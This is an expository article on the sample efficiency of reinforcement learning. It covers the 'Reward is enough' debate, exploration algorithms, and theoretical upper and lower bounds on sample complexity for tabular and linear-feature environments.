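# Sample efficiency of reinforcement learning and the limits on learning speed

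## What sample efficiency means and how the dispute began

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers have used the method to build programs that beat the strongest human players at Go, robots that pick up objects, and language models that solve competition mathematics. The method also has a reputation for needing huge amounts of practice. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* reported in June 2021 that an agent might need centuries' worth of play to master one computer game. Sample efficiency describes how much experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance; the less it needs, the more sample-efficient it is. Researchers disagree about how far this need can be reduced, and about whether it is an obstacle to building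 a machine that could learn most of what people learn.

### A small game

In a simple example game, the player moves through a five-by-five grid of rooms, starting in a corner. One room holds a key, and another, some distance from it, holds a locked chest. Entering the chest's room with the key opens the chest, which earns 1 point and ends the game. Taking an exit next to the start earns 0.1 points and also ends the game. If the player has neither opened the chest nor taken the exit after fifty moves, the game ends and the player scores nothing.

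The agent is the program that chooses the moves, and the environment is everything outside it, including the map and the rules. At each step the agent observes its state (the room it is in, and whether it holds the key), picks one of four actions (north, south, east or west), and receives a new state and a reward, which is zero on nearly every move. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Here a policy can be a table with fifty rows, one for each state. There are 4^50 possible tables, or roughly 10^30, which is far too many to try. If we ignore the move limit, what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning.

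The agent's aim is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates its effect. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps ahead and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps ahead, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. At γ = 0.8, the chest fifteen steps away would be worth less than 0.04, and the agent would be right to walk straight out of the exit.

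The agent has no map, so it has to enter the rooms to find out what they contain. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions affect what data it receives next, whereas in most other machine learning, such as learning to recognise cats from labelled photographs, the program receives the same data whatever it guesses. Suppose the grid agent stumbles on the exit in its first episode, collects 0.1, and from then on repeats the same actions. After a million episodes it will still have no data about the chest. *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments* noted in 2001 that the agent's experience does not come from a fixed distribution but depends on its policy, which keeps changing. An agent therefore has to explore, that is, to try actions for what they reveal and not for their immediate reward, even though it earns little in some episodes as a result.

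### Samples, computation and elapsed time

A sample is one unit of experience, which can mean a single step or a whole episode. In the grid game the two counts can differ by a factor of fifty, so a figure is hard to interpret without its unit. Theorists speak of sample complexity, which *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) defines as the number of interactions an agent needs to identify an approximately optimal policy. In a proof, the term means the number sufficient, or necessary, to come within a stated error of the best policy. The agent needs samples only because it starts without knowing the map and the rules. Given both, a program could calculate the best route through the fifty states using some computation and no samples.

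An agent can need far more samples than a person and still learn in less time, because samples, computation and elapsed time are separate measures. Suppose a person learns a one-minute game in 100 episodes, which takes 100 minutes, while an agent needs 100,000 episodes, or 69 days of continuous play. If the simulator runs at twenty times normal speed and 500 copies run in parallel, the agent can play all its episodes in ten minutes. If the computation to update its network takes another half hour, the agent finishes in 40 minutes, an hour sooner than the person.

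If a robot arm played a wooden version of the same game, the agent would need the full 69 days, because there would be only one arm, moving at normal speed. A different agent, which stops after each episode to plan for ten minutes, might need only 1,000 episodes.

| Learner (invented figures) | Episodes needed | Elapsed time in the simulator | Elapsed time on one physical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
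| Person | 100 | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Agent that acts without planning | 100,000 | 40 minutes | about 69 days |
| Agent that plans between episodes | 1,000 | about 7 days | about 8 days |

The planner is a hundred times more sample-efficient than its rival. This lets it finish well ahead on the wooden board, but in the simulator it finishes about a week behind. It also uses about twice as much computation there, since one processor planning for a week uses about 10,000 processor-minutes, while the rival's 500 processors use about 5,000 in ten minutes. Sample efficiency matters most where experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, and much less where a fast and faithful simulator exists. Most disputes about its practical importance stem from disagreement about which of these conditions the important tasks will meet.

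### Starting from nothing and starting from experience

The 100 episodes in the table exclude the person's lifetime of experience with keys, doors and screens, which let them guess at once that the key was for the chest. The agent's network started with random weights, and the agent had to discover even that walking north changes the room. The thousandfold ratio thus compares an agent learning from scratch with an adult adapting to a new task after decades of earlier training.

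Either kind of learner can appear on either side of the comparison. An agent might practise on 10,000 different grid games, with keys and chests in different places, and then open the chest in a new game on its third episode. An admirer will count three episodes, while a sceptic will count the 10,000 games as well. Both counts are correct, but the larger one reflects how much training it takes to produce such an agent, while the smaller one is a better guide to how the agent will handle a task it wasn't trained for. Researchers often describe this arrangement as a slow outer loop that shapes the learner and a fast inner loop in which the learner picks up the task at hand. For animals, evolution is one such outer loop.

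Some researchers in the field criticize the habit of measuring learning from scratch. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field should treat learning as adaptation rather than as the search for the solution to a task. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*. He described a person as living in a single world, in which chess and video games are merely different states that the person comes across. On that view, the experimenter draws the line between "earlier training" and "the new task". Sutton also pointed out that every child must learn about the world afresh, whereas engineers could train a digital learner once and copy the result. Any fair comparison has to account for this difference, because even a large number of training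 samples may be small per copy when divided among a million copies.

### The argument of "Reward is enough"

In May 2021, *Reward is enough*, by Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, broadened the dispute (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). It proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve one goal, maximising the reward of an agent acting in its environment. Perception, language, social skill and other abilities would then need no separate objectives.

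Silver and colleagues argue that in a rich enough environment, any behaviour that maximises reward must display many abilities, and the choice of reward hardly matters. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about them. They also imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and found a company.

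No designer can equip an agent in advance for everything a rich environment might hold. Someone born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears and ice, while someone born in Africa needs to know about lions and savannah, and no agent can store everything it might need to know. Some knowledge must be innate, since a newborn gazelle has no time to learn about lions by experiment, but the longer and richer an agent's life, the more it must learn. The most general way to learn is by trial and error, so an agent that can keep improving its reward must eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly calls for.

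The weak point in this argument is the phrase "in the end". The reasoning about squirrels and pebbles describes the best behaviour, but an agent could take a very long time to learn it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no "theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning agents". They write that the rate at which abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its inductive biases (the assumptions that make a learner favour some solutions over others), and that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. They conjecture, however, that powerful agents in complex environments "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence".

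As evidence, they point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It received a reward of zero until the last move of a game and then +1 or −1, yet it found new openings in Go and, when DeepMind applied the same method to chess, learned to protect its king. They also cite agents that learned Atari video games and robotic gripping, and they concede that all of these settings are far narrower than the natural world. More important here, a computer can play Go against itself far faster than experience arrives in ordinary life, so AlphaZero's success leaves open what would happen at that slower pace.

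The conjecture sets no limit on experience, so an agent that took a million years to learn would satisfy it. Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, told TechTalks that trial and error might suffice if time were unlimited, and in his own reply, TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless. That criticism is too harsh on the first half of the argument, which makes a definite claim about what successful behaviour requires, but it is fair to the second half, which depends mostly on the word "powerful". Sutton made much the same distinction when he told the psychologist Stephen Hanson, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that a single number can represent several conflicting aims, which is a separate issue from learning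 speed.

### Can so thin a signal teach so much?

Near the end of their paper, Silver and colleagues consider the objection that the reward signal may be too impoverished, and they ask whether sample-efficient agents that can maximise reward in complex, unknown environments necessarily exist. They answer that an effective agent can learn from much more than the reward, and name three other sources.

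One is the value function, the agent's prediction of the return from each state. Suppose the agent in the grid game opens the chest once, coming from the room next door. The value of being in that room with the key rises to 1. The next time the agent enters that room from the one before it, it can update the earlier room's value to 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without waiting for the episode to end. On a later visit, the value of the room before that rises to 0.98, and the increases continue backwards one room at a time. In Sutton's usual example, capturing a chess piece earns no reward but raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise reinforces the move that led to the capture.

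Predictive models are another source of information. Every step shows the agent what follows from an action, whether or not it brings a reward. An agent that has wandered through all twenty-five rooms can map them all before it earns a point, and then needs to open the chest only once to plan the shortest route to it. When Patel pressed Sutton in their interview on whether rewards supply enough information, Sutton relied mainly on this argument. He said that the agent learns its model of the world from all its sensations, and that the reward is a small but crucial part of that model.

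The last source is other agents. A baby learns by watching its mother, and Silver and colleagues speculate that an agent could gain knowledge just as efficiently by treating those around it as part of its environment. Sutton has since become less enthusiastic about this source. In 2025 he accepted that people pass on skills by imitation, but called it a small thing on top of trial-and-error and prediction learning.

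All three can save many samples, but none of them provides the guarantee. A value function spreads information only about rewards already found, so its table contains nothing about the chest until the agent first opens it. A model covers only the places the agent has been, so the agent still has to explore, which is the hard part in a world much larger than twenty-five rooms. Planning with the model also takes time, and Silver and colleagues stress that the environment does not pause while the agent plans, so a lion may attack before the agent has decided whether to run. Learning by watching others requires that somebody already has the skill. In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov (2022), a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, makes this point about a robot that is to learn what a spotless wine glass looks like. He argues that trial and error would take many attempts with a human judge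 always present, and that showing the robot good examples would speed up learning only by bringing in human intelligence.

Starting a company is the harder case, and here Glukhov and Sutton collide. A founder may get a handful of attempts in a lifetime. Glukhov doubts that so few trials let anyone estimate the expected reward or the rare disasters, or tell skill from luck. Sutton, when Patel put much the same case to him, replied that progress along the way raises the founder's prediction of success and so rewards the intermediate steps. That explains how a good value function would help. It does not explain where a founder on a first attempt got one. The predictions must carry over from other experience, which requires good generalisation, and in the same interview Sutton said that the field has no methods that are good at generalising from one state to another. (Patel thought the progress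 of language models in mathematics and programming told against him.)

So the 2021 answer gives reasons for hope but sets no bound on how much experience learning requires. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this. They observe that the difficulty of sample-efficient learning has led other researchers to make simplifying assumptions. They suspect that these assumptions only avoid problems that any broadly capable intelligence must face, and they choose to take on the full problem without them.

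The dispute has since concerned three questions. The first is in which environments a learner can be guaranteed to learn quickly, and in which no learner can, as hardness proofs establish for some. The second is how large the gap between machines and living learners is when the comparison counts the same kind of sample for both and treats earlier training alike. The third is whether the gap slows progress towards general agents, given that an agent with a fast simulator can make up for inefficient learning with more samples, while an agent with a single robot arm cannot.

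## Mathematical guarantees for small environments

Silver and colleagues could not guarantee fast learning because they wanted a guarantee that covered every kind of complex environment. Guarantees for environments with a modest number of states have existed for more than twenty years. The best are now nearly tight, meaning that the number of samples proven sufficient matches the number proven necessary for any learner, up to constant and logarithmic factors. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) collects these results and proves most of the main ones in full.

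### What a guarantee promises

Two tables describe a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. One gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action, called a state-action pair. The other gives the reward, which theorists scale to lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The grid game has 50 states and 4 actions, so it has 200 state-action pairs. Theorists call such an environment tabular because a learner can keep a separate table entry for every pair.

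The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent has to look. An agent that received the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so no policy can have a higher value. Theorists call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, a measure of how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

Most guarantees are "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The theorist chooses a tolerated error ε and a small probability of failure δ. After a stated number of samples, the learner must have a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Where chance plays a part, some probability of failure is unavoidable because any learner can draw unrepresentative samples.

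A PAC guarantee ignores how badly the agent does while it is learning. Regret measures exactly that. It adds up, over all K episodes, the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent used:

Regret(K) = Σ (V* − V^(π_k)), summed over episodes k = 1 to K

The grid agent that settled for the exit loses about 0.76 per episode at γ = 0.99, or 760,000 after a million episodes, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. A good learner's regret grows only as the square root of K, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues show that this also yields a PAC guarantee, because a policy picked at random from those the agent has used is then probably good.

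### The combination lock

One example is a lock with two buttons that opens only after a specific sequence of 20 presses. A wrong press ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 point for opening the lock.

An agent that presses at random opens the lock with probability 1 in 2^20 per episode, so it needs about a million episodes on average. Until then every episode earns zero, so an agent that learns from reward alone has nothing to learn from. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a distant reward. They add that nearly all the standard algorithms in practical use at the time explored by simple randomisation or a variant of it.

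Now suppose the lock has a display showing how many presses have been correct so far, and the agent remembers what it has tried. At each new position, it presses the left button first. If the episode ends, the right button must be the correct one for that position. Each failure settles one of the 20 positions, so the agent opens the lock by its 21st episode at the latest, and after about 11 on average. With 30 positions, random pressing would take about a billion episodes, while the systematic agent would need at most 31.

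Systematic exploration is fast here because the display lets the agent recognise 20 separate states and learn about each of them once. If the lock gave no sign of progress and accepted all 20 presses before it opened or stayed shut, the agent could rule out only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences per episode. Even if it never repeated a sequence, it would need about half a million episodes on average.

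### Treating the unknown as promising

In the late 1990s, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh developed E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), a general algorithm with a proof. E3 marks a state as known once the agent has tried its actions often enough to estimate where they lead. It then works out whether the known states already allow a nearly optimal return. If they do not, some plan must lead out of the known states reasonably quickly, and the agent follows it.

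R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, does not choose explicitly between exploring and exploiting. The agent assumes that every action it has not tried enough leads to the highest possible reward, and then follows whichever plan looks best. On the lock, it starts by assuming this of both buttons at every position. When a press ends the episode, that button's value drops to zero. Once the agent has solved seven positions, the most attractive plan is to go straight through them and press an untried button at the eighth.

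This works because the agent collects data only about the actions it chooses. If it underestimates an action, it avoids that action and may never discover the mistake, as happened to the grid agent at the exit. An optimistic estimate leads the agent to try the action. It loses nothing if the action is as good as estimated, and if the action is worse, the new data lower the estimate. This can happen only a limited number of times before the estimate falls below that of a better action.

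Where outcomes depend on chance, one disappointment proves little, and the agent needs a measure of how much doubt remains. Chen and colleagues trace the standard answer to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 on a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty:

score = average payout + √(2 log(T²/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of times the gambler has played that machine, and T is the total number of plays. The gambler always plays the machine with the highest score. Quadrupling N halves the bonus, so the gambler mostly stops playing a machine that pays Δ less than the best one after a number of plays proportional to 1/Δ². A machine that pays 0.1 less than the best may get 25 times as many plays as one that pays 0.5 less. Each of those plays loses only a fifth as much, so the total loss is five times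 as large.

Azar and colleagues extended the idea to full decision processes in 2017 with an algorithm called UCB-VI. After each episode, the agent updates its counts of which action led where. It then works backwards from the last step to the first. For every state and action, it adds together the immediate reward, the expected value of the next state, and a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. Because values pass backwards from step to step, uncertainty about a distant room raises the estimated value of every room on the way to it. The agent therefore travels to places it knows little about, which a slot-machine player never has to do.

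The proof starts from the fact that, with high probability, the bonuses keep every estimate at or above the true best value. The agent's loss in an episode is then at most the gap between its estimate and its policy's true average return. That gap comes mainly from the bonuses on the path the agent took. Because every visit shrinks a bonus and the table has a limited number of entries, the total loss over K episodes grows only as √K.

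### How many samples a simulator must supply

To separate the cost of exploring from the cost of averaging out chance, theorists imagine a simulator that the learner can query at will. The learner names any state and action, and the simulator returns one randomly drawn next state. A simple model-based method then works: query every state-action pair N times, use the observed frequencies as estimates of the true probabilities, and compute the best policy for the estimated environment. Chen and colleagues prove that the total number of samples this requires, each of them a single step, is

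SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case.

The factor SA appears because the outcome of one action in one state may be unrelated to the outcome of any other state-action pair, so the learner must sample every pair. The factor 1/ε² appears because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

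The cubic dependence on the horizon comes from the way estimation errors add up. Let γ = 0.9, so that values run up to 10 and the agent looks ahead about ten steps. After N samples of a pair, the estimate of the value that follows can be off by about 10/√N. Over ten steps, these errors add up to about 100/√N. Setting that equal to ε gives N = 10,000/ε², a fourth power of the horizon. This overestimates N because it assumes that chance can change the value by the full 10 at every step, while the return of the whole run cannot exceed 10. The variances therefore add up to about 10² over the whole horizon rather than 10 × 10², which removes one factor of ten and leaves the cube.

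With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 400 × 1,000 / 0.25 = 1.6 million samples, or 4,000 for each state-action pair. The tolerated error, ε, is 5 per cent of the largest possible value, which is 10. Raising γ to 0.99 with the same ε multiplies the number of samples by a thousand, to 1.6 billion. But it also raises the largest possible value to 100, and if ε rises in proportion, to 5, the number of samples increases only tenfold, to 16 million.

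For the lower limit, Chen and colleagues use an environment with two states and one action. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step, with a small chance at each step of moving permanently to the second, which gives no reward. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, they compare a version where this chance is about 3.7 per cent with one where it is about 2.6 per cent. The first state's value is 7.5 in one version and 8.1 in the other, so a learner must tell the versions apart to estimate that value to within 0.25. A hundred samples will contain about four or about three such moves, depending on the version, and the difference could easily be luck. A thousand will contain about 37 or 26, and the difference begins to show. No algorithm can avoid this difficulty, because the samples contain no other information that distinguishes the two versions.

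The 1.6 million figure is sufficient at ε = 0.5, but the monograph's lower limit does not show that it is necessary, because that limit covers only errors below 1/(32(1−γ)), or about 0.31 at γ = 0.9. The constants also matter, since in the two-state example the formula gives 16,000 samples for the pair, while the proof rules out success only up to 48. The formula reliably describes how the requirement grows, but it is much less reliable as a count for any one problem.

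The formula also gives the number of samples needed in the worst case over all environments of a given size. For the grid game, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that number is 20 billion. But a move in the grid game always has the same result. A learner that knew this in advance could query each of the 200 state-action pairs once and calculate the best route, using a hundred million times fewer samples.

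The number of samples needed also depends on the method. Q-learning, a classic algorithm on which many agents that play video games are based, updates its estimate of each action's value directly from samples and never builds a model of the environment. The number of samples it needs grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, which raises the total in the example of 100 states by another factor of ten. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods reach the best possible rate even when data are scarcest, but use more memory and computation. It is an open question whether any model-free method can match them across the whole range of sample sizes while still using less memory.

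### Learning in real episodes

Outside a simulator, an agent cannot jump to a state of its choice. It has to get there. The standard theory of this case uses episodes of exactly H steps, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and no discounting, so that values run up to H. It also lets the transition probabilities differ from one step of the episode to the next. Under these conventions, and for a small enough ε, the optimal requirement is

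SAH³ / ε² episodes, or SAH⁴ / ε² steps

again up to constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, this comes to 1.6 million episodes, or 16 million steps. A machine that took one step per second would be busy for about six months.

The extra factor of ten compared with the earlier example comes from letting the rules change at every step, which forces the agent to learn ten tables instead of one. Exploration doesn't explain the increase, because learning from a simulator under the same conventions also takes SAH⁴/ε² samples. For an agent that explores optimistically, having to reach each state through its own actions therefore adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed in the long run, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat surprising.

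The regret bound for UCB-VI has two parts, √(SAH³K) and S²AH³, and only the first has the optimal form. In the example, the second part is 40 million. Spread over 1.6 million episodes, that allows a loss of 25 per episode in a game where the total reward per episode can't exceed 10, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at that stage. The second part becomes negligible only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is 4 billion here. Later researchers have worked to remove this waiting period, and theorists now know the limits of the episodic case even when samples are few.

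The corresponding problem without episodes, in which an agent with discounted rewards learns from one unbroken stream of experience, is still not fully solved. This case most resembles the life of an animal, or Sutton's picture of a person living in a single world, since neither can start again.

### Exploring before the reward is known

An agent that faces many tasks in the same environment can benefit from learning the environment once and reusing that knowledge. Jin and colleagues studied an extreme version of this, in which the agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task hard, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the data it already has.

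For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm defines its own reward, which is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm on each reward to find policies that reach that state at that step, then collects data by following policies drawn at random from all those it found. It can ignore states that even the best policy would reach only once in a million attempts, since they hardly affect any policy's return.

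Jin and colleagues prove that preparing for every possible reward takes about S times as many episodes as learning for one known reward. The transition table has S²A entries, and a single task depends on only a small part of the information in them, but a worst-case reward can make any part of it matter. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) show in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the extra episodes are unnecessary if the agent has to prepare only for a fixed list of rewards that is not too long, even though it sees none of them while exploring. It then needs SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as if it had known a single reward from the start.

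| What the learner has | Samples needed, up to constants and logarithms | 100 states, 4 actions, horizon 10, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator, discounted rewards | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) steps | 1.6 million steps |
| Real episodes, one known reward | SAH³/ε² episodes | 1.6 million episodes |
| Real episodes, a fixed list of rewards revealed later | SAH³/ε² episodes | 1.6 million episodes |
| Real episodes, any reward revealed later | S²AH³/ε² episodes | 160 million episodes |

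These results address the concern that reward carries too little information to learn from. In a small environment, an agent uses nearly all its samples to learn what its actions do, and the difficulty comes from the number of states it has to visit. Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward is typically not the statistical obstacle.

### Why the guarantees do not reach a general agent

Every rate in the table grows at least in proportion to S, and S grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe the environment. Adding ten lamps to the grid game, each either on or off, raises the number of states from 50 to 51,200, and adding thirty raises it to more than 50 billion. An agent that sees a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, each either black or white, faces 2^7056 possible images, a number with 2,125 digits. It could never visit each of them once, let alone thousands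 of times.

A better algorithm cannot save the guarantee in this form either, because the lower limit also grows with S. To prove this for larger environments, Chen and colleagues construct a family of nearly identical environments. In one of them, the same default action is best in every state. In each of the others, a single state has a different best action, and the remaining states give no information about which state it is. With 100 states and 4 actions, the family has 298 members. A learner can find out which one it is in only by testing every state, which is infeasible with 2^7056 states.

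Real game screens differ from this family in that almost none of the possible images ever appear in a given game, and two images that differ by one pixel usually call for the same action. A person who has learnt to avoid a ghost on the left of the screen does not have to relearn this when it appears on the right. The tabular guarantees do not use these similarities, because they treat every state separately. A learner in a large environment must generalise from one state to others, typically by function approximation, which means estimating values with a parametrised function such as a neural network. Any guarantee for such a learner must rest on assumptions about how the states resemble one another.

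## Mathematical limits in large and unknown environments

The simplest assumption of this kind is that a short list of numbers, called features, describes each state and action well enough to predict its value. A chess program might count pawns, castles and open lines, multiply each count by a weight, and add up the results. The last layer of many neural networks also computes a weighted sum of features, which the earlier layers extract. Since 2019, theorists have proved that even when a weighted sum of d features gives the right values, the number of samples needed is not, in general, guaranteed to depend on d instead of the number of states. They have also looked for further conditions that would guarantee this.

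### Why episodes are harder to reuse than labelled examples

Supervised learning, which learns from labelled examples, has guarantees that do not depend on the number of possible inputs. Picking a rule whose error is within ε of the best of N candidates takes about log N / ε² examples, according to *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade. With ε = 0.1, and leaving constants aside, a million candidates take some 1,400 examples and a trillion take 2,800. The number of examples needed grows slowly because the learner can test every candidate on every example.

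An episode shows what followed from one sequence of actions, so it tests only the policies that would have acted in the same way. In 2000, Kearns, Mansour and Ng analysed an agent that acts at random and reuses each episode for every policy that agrees with it. To find a policy within ε of the best of N policies, the agent needs about A^H log N / ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. The formula does not include the number of states, so the agent can generalise to states it has never seen. But with two actions, the factor A^H is about a thousand for 10 steps and about 10^15 for 50. Without further assumptions, no method can avoid this factor, because the environment might work like a combination lock, rewarding only one sequence of actions and giving no sign of progress towards it.

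### Accurate features that contain no information

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that good features do not always remove the exponential factor. An agent can still face an exponential search even when its features can predict every value to within a small error.

One example is a tree of corridors that forks in two at every step. After 20 forks the agent arrives in one of 1,048,576 rooms, one of which holds a reward of 1. The agent has a complete map, and the only thing it doesn't know is where the reward is, so the difficulty is not exploration in the usual sense.

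A separate random vector of length 1 in d dimensions can supply each room's d features. When d is large, two such vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so multiplying their matching features and adding the products gives a number close to 0. Doing the same with a vector and itself gives exactly 1. If the weights are the features of the rewarded room, the weighted sum is 1 for that room and nearly 0 for all the others, which is almost exactly right everywhere. To keep every error at or below 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough for a million rooms, and about 22,000 are enough for a trillion.

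These features do not help the agent at all. Someone could have drawn them before deciding where to put the reward, and the right weights are simply the features of the room the agent is looking for. It still has to try half the rooms on average. In general, if ζ is the largest error of the best weighted sum, the number of episodes an agent may need is at least of the order of

min( S, 2^H, exp(dζ²/16) )

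to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a policy within ½ of the best. Because neural networks can represent any weighted sum of their inputs, the same limit applies to an agent that knows only that some network fits the values well.

A supervised learner predicting the reward in randomly drawn rooms of the same tree would do well by always answering zero, since it would be wrong about only one room in a million. The agent's return, however, depends entirely on that room. More generally, a supervised learner faces test cases from the same source as its training examples, whereas an agent that improves its policy reaches states where its predictions have not been checked. Du and colleagues interpret the hardness as a mismatch of this kind, since the agent has no information about which states require accurate predictions.

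Features that represent the best policy exactly do not help either. In the tree, a single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, can represent that policy if each level has its own weight. The signs of the 20 weights give the route, so finding them is as hard as finding the room. Du and colleagues prove that learning can take exponentially many samples even when the linear formula scores the best action above the others by a clear margin, a property that makes supervised classification much easier. An agent that can watch an expert no longer needs that many. In the tree, a single demonstration is enough, which supports Silver and colleagues' claim that other agents can be a rich source of information.

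### How much error is too much?

Two replies appeared in November 2019, a few weeks after the original result. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, showed that the difficulty of learning depends on the product ζ√d, where ζ is the error and d is the number of features. Random features can reach a given accuracy only if there are enough of them, and for a million actions the original construction requires ζ√d to be at least 10.5. If ζ√d is below 0.01, an agent can find an action within ¼ of the best in a number of trials that grows roughly in proportion to d. When a few features leave only a small error, they must contain real information about the reward, because so few random features could not be that accurate. Neither result covers the wide range between the two thresholds, although Van Roy and Dong chose 0.01 for simplicity and their full condition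 is less strict.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gave a method for choosing among a huge number of actions when each choice brings an immediate reward without noise. The learner tests a small set of actions whose features point in well-spread directions and fits the feature weights to the results. With d features, an error of ζ at each tested action then leads to an error of at most about ζ√(2d) at an untested one. With 100 features and ζ = 0.008, about 630 tests are enough to find an action within 0.25 of the best, however many actions there are. Reducing the error to near ζ would again require exponentially many tests.

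The guarantee is weaker for longer tasks. Given a simulator and features that fit the values of all policies to within ζ, the method of Lattimore and colleagues needs about d/(ζ²(1−γ)⁴) single-step samples, and its final loss can be of the order of ζ√d/(1−γ)². For 100 features and γ = 0.9, this loss is 1,000 times the feature error. Values run up to 10 in this case, so limiting the loss to 1 would require features accurate to about one part in 10,000 of that range, apart from constants. Nobody would expect a trained network to be that accurate in every state of a complicated environment.

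More experience does not necessarily eliminate the loss caused by feature error. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) gives a lower bound for one-step problems in which the best action beats the next by Δ. Once the feature error exceeds roughly Δ/√d, where d is the number of features, regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites another proof that a loss of order ζ per round is unavoidable under the usual uniform definition of error, where ζ is the maximum error over all actions.

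### Exact features are not enough either

This left open whether an agent could learn quickly if a weighted sum of the features gave the best policy's values exactly. Wen and Van Roy had already proved in 2013 that it could in environments without randomness. With d features, their agent acts suboptimally at most d times, no matter how many episodes it runs, because there are only d unknown weights and each informative mistake removes one degree of freedom.

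*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) constructs environments with random rewards in which an agent with exact features still needs a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d, the number of features, and H, the number of steps in an episode. Only the rewards at the last step are random. In the early steps, one action is much better than the rest, but the agent has to find it among exponentially many. At the last step, the agent could work out the weights from a few well-chosen actions without noise, but the differences in value there are exponentially small and the noise hides them. The limit holds even if the agent has a simulator that can start from any state.

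Fast learning becomes possible with a simulator if the best action in every state is clearly better than the next best. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that this condition does not help an agent that has to play real episodes. In their environments, the best action is always better than the next best by at least 1/24, and the agent chooses among exponentially many actions, one of which is special. Any other action leads to a new state with a probability of at most ¾, and otherwise the episode is effectively over. The agent learns nothing about the special action unless it happens to take that action or survives to the last step. The chance of surviving 50 steps without taking it is below one in a million.

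An agent with a simulator could go straight to the last step and collect the information there. Doing so saves almost no samples in small environments but can save exponentially many in large ones, an advantage of fast simulators that does not appear in the tabular theory. Both constructions depend on an exponential number of actions, however, and Wang and colleagues left open whether a moderate number would be enough for such a limit.

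### Conditions that restore fast learning

Fast learning becomes possible again if the environment's dynamics are simple as well as its values. In a linear transition model, for example, the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of d features, and the reward is another weighted sum of the same features. The expected value of the next state is then also a weighted sum of these features, whatever values the agent currently assigns to the states, so the agent can work backwards from the last step using only functions it can represent. The tree's dynamics are far from simple in this sense. Each choice at the last fork leads to a different room, so the model would need about a million features, one for every room.

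A weaker condition, linear Bellman completeness, requires only that working back one step from any weighted sum of the features gives another weighted sum of them. Adding even a sensible feature can destroy the guarantee, because the condition must then also hold for the new weighted sums that the feature creates.

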